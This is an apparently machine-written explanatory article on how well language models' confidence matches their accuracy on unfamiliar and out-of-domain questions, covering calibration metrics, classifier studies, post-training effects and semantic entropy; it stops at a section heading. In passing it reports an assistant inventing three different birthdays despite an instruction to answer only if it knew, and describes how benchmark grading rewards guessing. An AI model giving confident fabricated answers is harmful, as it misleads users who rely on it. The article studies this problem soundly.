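# How confident language models are on out-of-domain and unfamiliar questions

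## What confidence means, and how classifiers lose it on unfamiliar data

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. With $x$ for the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

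$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text, but someone reading its answer wants to know the probability that the answer is correct. The model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant as that second probability. The two can differ because the same correct answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which divides its probability among them. A popular misconception can also be very probable text despite being false.

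Developers build language models in two stages. Pretraining on a huge corpus of web pages, books and code produces a base model, which only predicts the next token. Post-training, which combines instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant.

There are four common ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. Token probability uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Sampling consistency draws several answers to one question and measures how often they agree in meaning. Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in the model's output, usually in reply to a prompt that asks how sure it is. A trained predictor is a second, smaller model that learns from graded examples to estimate whether an answer is correct, often from the first model's internal states. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) count five methods in *Calibration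 Is Not Enough* because they separate predictors that use the answer's content from methods that use internal states.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of the answers is correct:

$$P(o=1\mid c=p)=p.$$

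Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, $\bar c-\bar o$; a negative value is underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

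$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is a separate property: whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{+}>c_{-})+\tfrac12P(c_{+}=c_{-}).$$

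A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

For example, a model might give ten answers, six of them correct. Its confidence is 0.9 on four answers (three correct), 0.7 on another four (two correct) and 0.4 on the last two (one correct). Mean confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.12. With one bin per confidence level, the gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. The ECE is larger than the overconfidence because it uses absolute gaps, so the underconfidence at 0.4 adds to the total instead of offsetting the other gaps. The squared errors add up to 2.52, for a Brier score of 0.252. Of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has higher confidence in 11 and ties in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

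The table adds two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, as above | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| 0.99 to each correct answer, 0.95 to each wrong one | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.361 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The scores of 0.99 and 0.95 are badly calibrated but rank the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.97 would discard every error and keep every correct answer. The flat 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because anyone with a sample of graded answers can learn to read 0.95 as "wrong", whereas relabelling a constant score can't separate good answers from bad.

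The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It equals $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, plus the average squared calibration gap, minus the variance of accuracy between bins. For the model's original confidences this is 0.240 + 0.027 − 0.015 = 0.252. The flat 0.6 scores better because the original confidences' penalty for miscalibration (0.027) is larger than their gain from ranking (0.015).

AUROC can also mislead, because an estimator can score well over a mixed set of questions just by picking out the hard ones, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that always returned 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. An estimator that returned each question's success rate, ignoring the answer itself, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

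ECE also depends on the bins. In the worked example, a single bin would lower it from 0.16 to 0.12, because the underconfident answers would offset some of the overconfident ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 bins with equal numbers of examples, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 bins of equal width. It is therefore safer to compare ECE within one study than between studies.

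### Outside of what?

An ordinary classifier learns from one labelled dataset, so "out of domain" means drawn from a different distribution than that dataset. A language model is trained on several distributions, and a question can lie outside one but inside another. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes the distributions of pretraining, finetuning and test data, and classifies shifts by which of these they occur between. Three cases matter for confidence.

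A question can fall outside three sets of data. The first is the pretraining data. The base model then lacks the knowledge needed to answer, and the question is unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary. The second is the post-training data, when the question has a format or style that the assistant wasn't trained on. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes different symptoms for these two cases: plausible but false answers when pretraining fell short, and nonsensical output when finetuning did. The third is the data used to fit a confidence estimator. If an estimator was fitted on trivia and now has to score medical answers, medicine is out of domain for the estimator even if the language model was trained on many medical textbooks. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020)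 found that a BERT question-answering model was overconfident out of domain. It kept the model's data separate from the estimator's data because the two can have different domains.

Experimenters control the estimator's data and often know the finetuning data, but it is hard to show that a question lies outside the pretraining data. They would have to search trillions of tokens for a fact that might appear in paraphrase, in another language or in a table, and many models' corpora are not public. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found a growing share of what it calls assumed shifts, where researchers say they test generalisation but never check how the test data relates to the training data. In most of these, the assumed shift is directly between the pretraining corpus and the test set.

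One way to avoid this problem is to build the training corpus oneself. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a character-level model trained from scratch only on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors. Typing errors in the test stories are then truly out of distribution, and the experimenters can control how many there are. However, the model and the shift have little to do with the questions people ask an assistant.

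For real models, researchers use proxies, the most direct of which is corpus frequency. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the pretraining documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Accuracy rises with this count, and the evidence for the link is causal as well as correlational. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same relation across languages in OLMo, a model with an open corpus, from early in pretraining onwards. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of the open model Pythia-12B rises with the frequency of an entity and, less strongly, with the frequency of the particular name the question uses for it. Frequency measures how thin the coverage is but does not prove that information is absent, and outsiders can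 measure it only if they can search the corpus.

Using recent events or invented names comes closer to proving that an answer was absent from the training data. A corpus that closed in March cannot contain the result of a match played in June, or facts about a person the experimenter has just invented. But the question's wording, the type of event and the style of name may still closely resemble the training data.

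The last proxy is the base model's own error rate. Kang and colleagues give the base model a few example questions followed by the question of interest, sample 12 answers, and treat the question as more unfamiliar the more of those answers are wrong. This works without access to the corpus, but it does not separate missing knowledge from difficulty. A long multiplication may score as unfamiliar even though the corpus contains plenty of arithmetic. Because errors define the scale, accuracy is also guaranteed to fall as "unfamiliarity" rises, so only the change in confidence along the scale is informative.

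### What shift does to classifiers

Research on classifiers provides the standard of comparison. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A simple measure of its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this measure on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They point out that the exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability, so softmax rarely produces the uniform distribution that would indicate ignorance.

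In domain, confidence separated right from wrong predictions well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.93 and 0.87 for classifiers of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Mean confidence on the wrong predictions was still 0.86, 0.80 and 0.66, respectively. That alone does not prove miscalibration, since even a calibrated classifier makes some errors at high confidence. The digit classifier failed more clearly on pictures of random noise, which contain no digit but received a mean confidence of 0.91. Real digits scored even higher, so confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

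Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and ran it on tweets and weblogs. On tweets, its mean confidence was 0.81, and using confidence to distinguish tweets from newspaper text gave an AUROC of 0.80. On weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose, mean confidence was higher, at 0.93, and the AUROC was only 0.61. Some of that confidence may be deserved, because familiar prose is easier to tag. But the comparison suggests that softmax confidence depends on how strange the input looks, so it may not fall when a language model is asked an unfamiliar question in ordinary English.

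Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as data drifts away from the training set, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had not done. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertisements, then tested them without retraining on increasingly shifted data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, trained on the 37-million-example Criteo dataset, they replaced a rising share of the categorical features with random tokens.

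They also compared remedies. The standard one is temperature scaling, which divides every score $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Researchers fit $T$ on held-out data from the training domain, and a $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence without changing the predicted class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had shown that calibration got worse in modern networks even as their accuracy improved, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective fix. Another remedy is an ensemble, which here averages the probabilities of ten networks that start from different random weights.

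The table shows how ECE varies across the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions have an ECE at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter have an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
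| ImageNet | none | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | none | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Ad clicks | temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ad clicks | ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling helped on the image data, but ECE was still 0.18 or more on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. It made results worse on the advertisement data. Ensembles performed best on shifted images but made little difference to ECE on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts for the advertisement models and found that most of the deterioration came from miscalibration rather than lost discrimination.

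Their text classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, which sorted posts from ten newsgroups with 95.5% accuracy. They then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated corpus. None of its labels fit these texts, so they tested whether it spread its predicted probabilities more evenly across the labels. With most methods, the probabilities spread most on the unrelated sentences and less on the other newsgroups, the same order as with tweets and weblogs. Temperature scaling added little uncertainty on the other newsgroups. Results were worse in a test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown species. Among predictions with at least 0.9 confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

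These experiments include two kinds of shift that also occur with questions. In the first, the input is unfamiliar but still has a correct answer, as with a blurred photograph of a cat or a question about an obscure village. In the second, no answer is correct, as with a post from an unknown newsgroup or a question about a person who never existed. Accuracy, and therefore calibration, is informative only for the first kind, while the only good outcome for the second is low confidence.

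Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that calibration decayed more slowly under shift in some newer designs, and that larger models were better calibrated under shift. More pretraining data did not explain this, since a 300-fold increase left ECE essentially unchanged for one family of models. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, on eight tasks. Classifiers finetuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both in and out of domain. Improving calibration under shift often made it somewhat worse in domain.

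*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a case where expected calibration error (ECE) misleads. Recent image classifiers such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094. On shifted data, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both older and newer models, but because the newer ones had started out underconfident, this brought them closer to calibration and lowered their ECE. On a second ImageNet test set, their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on the ordinary photographs to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two heaviest levels of distortion.

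Broadly pretrained models can also become overconfident on unfamiliar data. Lehmann and colleagues froze 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks, and trained a linear classifier on the features of each to label satellite and aerial pictures. Researchers train predictors on a language model's internal states in a similar way. Mean accuracy was 0.84 on clear pictures, 0.34 under moderate synthetic cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest. Nearly every encoder became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. ECE was around 0.04 on clear pictures and between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, and neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could compensate for the increase.

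The classifier pattern comes down to three claims that one can test on a language model:

1. **Confidence falls under shift, but by less than accuracy.** Overconfidence, $\bar c-\bar o$, therefore rises. The test has to use this signed difference, because ECE can improve when a model starts out underconfident. It also needs a control for difficulty, since harder questions bring more overconfidence even within one domain (the hard–easy effect).
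2. **Calibration fitted in domain does not carry over.** A temperature, or any other correction learned from familiar questions, leaves a larger ECE on unfamiliar ones, and under a severe shift it can be worse than no correction.
3. **Ranking worsens.** AUROC is lower on shifted data, or on a mixture of familiar and shifted data, than on familiar data alone.

Worse ranking has the least evidence of the three, because most of these studies report ECE and accuracy under shift, not AUROC. Kamath and colleagues give a good argument for expecting it on mixtures of familiar and shifted data. If a model is overconfident on only some inputs, its errors on those inputs will get higher confidence than its correct answers on the others. The argument does not apply to shifted data alone, where a classifier could in principle keep its ranking while its calibration gets much worse.

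## Token probabilities: why pretraining calibrates them and where that stops

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions. The experimenter shows the model a question with lettered options and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. The format was crucial to calibration. The model has to see the options before choosing one, and each option should correspond to a single token.

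The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters only compare the options with each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. Good calibration on answer letters is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when every answer it is considering is wrong.

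### Whole answers

Open-ended questions have no option letters whose probabilities can be compared, so the obvious substitute is the probability of the whole answer. This can rank answers wrongly because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. If a model is certain that the answer is George Washington but divides its probability equally among four wordings, each gets 0.25, while a wrong answer that has only one natural wording might get 0.4 on another question.

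Length also lowers the score, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of about 0.00003. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested a score that multiplies together a confidence for each token, on scientific answers that averaged hundreds or thousands of tokens. The score was close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

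The usual remedy is length normalization, which takes the geometric mean of the $T$ token probabilities:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}.$$

Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities stops long answers from scoring near zero, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 1 and the one that names the person has a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.98, while the probability of the whole answer is 0.1.

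The score also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five post-trained models on four datasets and computed each answer's length-normalized score after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level. A threshold fitted under one prompt can therefore fail under another even if the questions stay the same.

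P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model a multiple-choice question about its own answer. The experimenter shows the model the answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of "A". This needs no extra training, unlike P(IK), which is trained to predict whether the model can answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated without worked examples, with typical values near 0.5, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

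The worked examples improved calibration more than ranking. They came from the same evaluation as the test questions, so they gave the estimator in-domain data, which someone working in an unfamiliar field may not have.

### The loss argument

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model might be calibrated about the meaning of its answers when its training only concerns tokens. They start by adding up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing. If $B$ is a function that assigns each answer $z$ to a group by meaning, the probability of group $k$ on question $x$ is

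$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x).$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group of answers with the same meaning. To estimate it, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers from the model's unmodified distribution. If 35 of them name Paris, the estimated semantic confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy, so that the largest group is correct for 70% of questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7. Semantic entropy, a related measure, uses the spread across all the groups.

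Now suppose that it is correct only 60% of the time. One could scale down every answer in the largest group until the group's total is 0.6, and scale up all other answers to fill the remaining 0.4. Pretraining minimizes the average negative log probability of the true text, and on these questions the adjustment changes that loss by

$$-\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)\approx-0.023$$

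per answer. The miscalibrated model has missed an improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its semantic confidence, would lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, and there are proofs of related but weaker claims.

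To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model has to change the probability of the first token, before any answer exists, so it needs an estimate of which answer it is going to give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small addition to the model can make the adjustment. The model needs only the distribution of its own answers, not the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect the adjustment to be easy to learn, and a base model to be semantically calibrated, when the model can predict that distribution from the question alone.

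The argument also suggests why image classifiers are less consistently calibrated. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, so they often keep training while the held-out loss rises, which can make the classifiers overconfident.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested mathematics with GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and factual knowledge with TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought).

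Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every experiment, including models with under a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. The SimpleQA result is the most relevant to unfamiliar questions, because the questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Evidently, a base model can lack many of the answers and still have appropriately low confidence, at least when the questions are of a common type.

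They also tested the self-prediction condition directly by training a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers straight from a GSM8K question. Where the add-on learned this distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly, and calibration error was high, when the models used chain of thought and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

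Chain of thought breaks the condition because a model often cannot predict the result of a calculation before doing it. On the mathematics datasets, chain of thought made base models underconfident. Their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if the right answer gets 60% of the samples on every question, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 1. Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

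### Rare fields

Pretraining loss is averaged over the whole corpus, but calibration is measured on a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote. Their argument requires that no easy adjustment to the model would lower its loss on any single evaluation distribution, which they consider plausible if that distribution makes up a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. In an appendix, they add that the model must also be able to recognize which distribution a question comes from.

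The argument therefore gives no assurance for rare fields, although they do not draw this conclusion. Suppose that 99% of the questions with a confidence of 0.7 come from common subjects, where the model is right 70.3% of the time, and 1% come from a rare field, where it is right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, so no adjustment based on confidence alone would help. An adjustment that applied only to the rare field would reduce the loss by 0.19 per answer there, but by only 0.002 on average across all the questions. If the field made up one question in a million, the average reduction would be 0.0000002, and training would put almost no pressure on the model to learn the adjustment.

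Base models may still be calibrated in rare fields. A pattern learned on common subjects, such as spreading probability over several names when the evidence is weak, could carry over. Whether it does has to be tested, because the answer doesn't follow from the loss argument.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't representative of the training data, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues had already found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered answer options, so any failure may depend on the format.

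Even perfect calibration would not stop a base model from giving false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the share of a base model's output that is false:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones, and $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of plausible valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, false statements far outnumber valid ones and there is no pattern to learn, so the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

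A calibrated base model that has not learned a person's birthday would therefore still give a date, but would assign little probability to any particular one. Kalai and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an assistant, DeepSeek-V3. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base model as highly calibrated on part of MMLU and shows that calibration clearly worsened after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect on six newer models. The table gives ECE on MMLU, calculated from the confidence in all four options. The post-trained models used their chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the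 assistant's.

| Model | Letters, base | Letters, post-trained | P(True), base | P(True), post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of option-letter probabilities by 0.131 on average without the chat template, and using the template added another 0.027. P(True) was also biased by where the answer appeared, averaging 0.158 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when the same answer was in the user's.

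Reinforcement learning may harm calibration because it rewards good responses rather than the accurate probabilities that pretraining rewards. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and every alternative has less, a model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time, which makes its semantic confidence 1. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version finetuned to imitate example responses and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The base and imitation-finetuned models, both trained on the kind of loss used in pretraining, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

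Grading also encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers generally do not measure calibration, so they don't notice when it gets worse.

If post-training does concentrate probability on one answer, calibration should worsen most on unfamiliar questions. On a familiar question, the base model may already give one answer 95% of its probability, so little changes. On an unfamiliar one, the leading answer might have 10%, so raising it towards 100% creates a large calibration error. This is an inference from the objective, but it is consistent with the limiting case, in which a model that always puts all its probability on one answer is overconfident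 by 1 minus its accuracy.

Kadavath and colleagues found that temperature scaling with a single temperature, $T = 2.5$, largely restored an assistant's calibration on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature scaling cannot correct.

Later models show how that could happen. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. A correction fitted to graded answers brought GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.048 or less on every benchmark, but the correction could not rank answers that shared a raw confidence of 1.0.

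### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are post-trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Müller and colleagues gave base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models multiple-choice questions and measured how they distributed probability across the letters for their final answer. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question, although the Mistral models were an exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, both reasoning models, did the same after settling on one option early in their reasoning. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and were calibrated about as well as base models or better, but their reasoning was much longer. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

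On long written answers, P(True) was close to 1 for many models and had no meaningful relation to correctness, but agreement between repeated answers stayed well calibrated. This calibration is better than Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would predict for chain of thought, although the theory does not rule it out.

ECE for the letter probabilities was higher on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU. GSM8K and GPQA require more reasoning but are not necessarily further from the pretraining data, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

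*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.327 to 0.424 for standard scores computed over a whole reasoning trace, and 0.130 for a score based on counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what comes next. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted standard corrections to token scores on mathematics questions. These corrections generally reduced calibration error in domain, but how well they transferred depended on the model and the dataset.

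## Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling consistency, also known as self-consistency, needs only the text of the model's answers. The confidence is the largest group's share of the samples. Semantic entropy uses all the groups. If $\pi_x(k)$ is the share of group $k$ on question $x$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_k \pi_x(k)\ln\pi_x(k).$$

The disagreement score is 0 when every answer agrees, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. It can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone maps it to accuracy.

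The standard method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers at temperature 1 and grade a separate answer sampled at a low temperature. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model (GPT-3.5 in most of their tests) judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. One version of the method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, and it performed about as well.

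Suppose a model answers ten times where a little-known engineer was born. Six answers name Leeds in various wordings, two name York, one names Hull and one names Bradford. The largest share is 0.6, and the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1+0.1\ln0.1)\approx1.09.$$

If the other four answers had all named York, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would drop to 0.67. The maximum entropy for ten samples is $\ln 10\approx2.30$, which occurs when no two agree.

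Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will produce ten matching samples in about 35% of attempts, so complete agreement does not prove that the model is certain.

The method also takes a lot of compute, starting with eleven calls to the model instead of one. Grouping the answers then means checking each new one in both directions against one member of every existing group, which takes 18 entailment checks if all ten answers agree and 90 if no two do. The checks are short, but the sampled answers may be long. For their benchmark, Müller and colleagues sampled ten answers for each of the four options in a GPQA question. Reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per answer, or roughly 168,000 tokens per question.

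### Why missing knowledge scatters the answers

A model can lack a fact and still have learned what sort of answer fits. Asked to name an obscure person's father, it can produce many plausible men's names but has little basis for choosing one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined how this happens inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When these models recall a fact, their early layers build a representation of the subject, their middle layers carry that information to the position where the answer begins, and their upper layers extract the answer. With little-known subjects, the representation was usually weaker, less information reached the answer position, and the model spread its probability over many candidates. Repeated samples then give different answers, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

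Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this disagreement predicts errors. They used five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic, with assistants from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a predictor trained on the model's hidden states. The trained predictor got worse when its training questions came from another dataset. Semantic entropy requires fitting only a threshold, which is an advantage in an unfamiliar field, but the model that groups the answers must still group them correctly by meaning.

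"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The study split the biographies into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Entropy over these answers and the original claim separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The test was small, but the people in it are less familiar than the subjects of most trivia questions.

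### When the grouping goes wrong

Answers can differ without the model being uncertain about the fact. For example, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 and sometimes just to 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the entailment test put the answers in separate groups and semantic entropy wrongly indicated an error. Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem, because different answers may be right under different readings.

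A looser rule for grouping answers can merge ones that differ, and the choice of rule can greatly change how much agreement is measured. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions under a rule based on pairs of adjacent words, and on 79% under a rule based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Müller and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing only the final number or verdict of each answer, but open-ended questions rarely allow that.

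### When the model repeats one wrong answer

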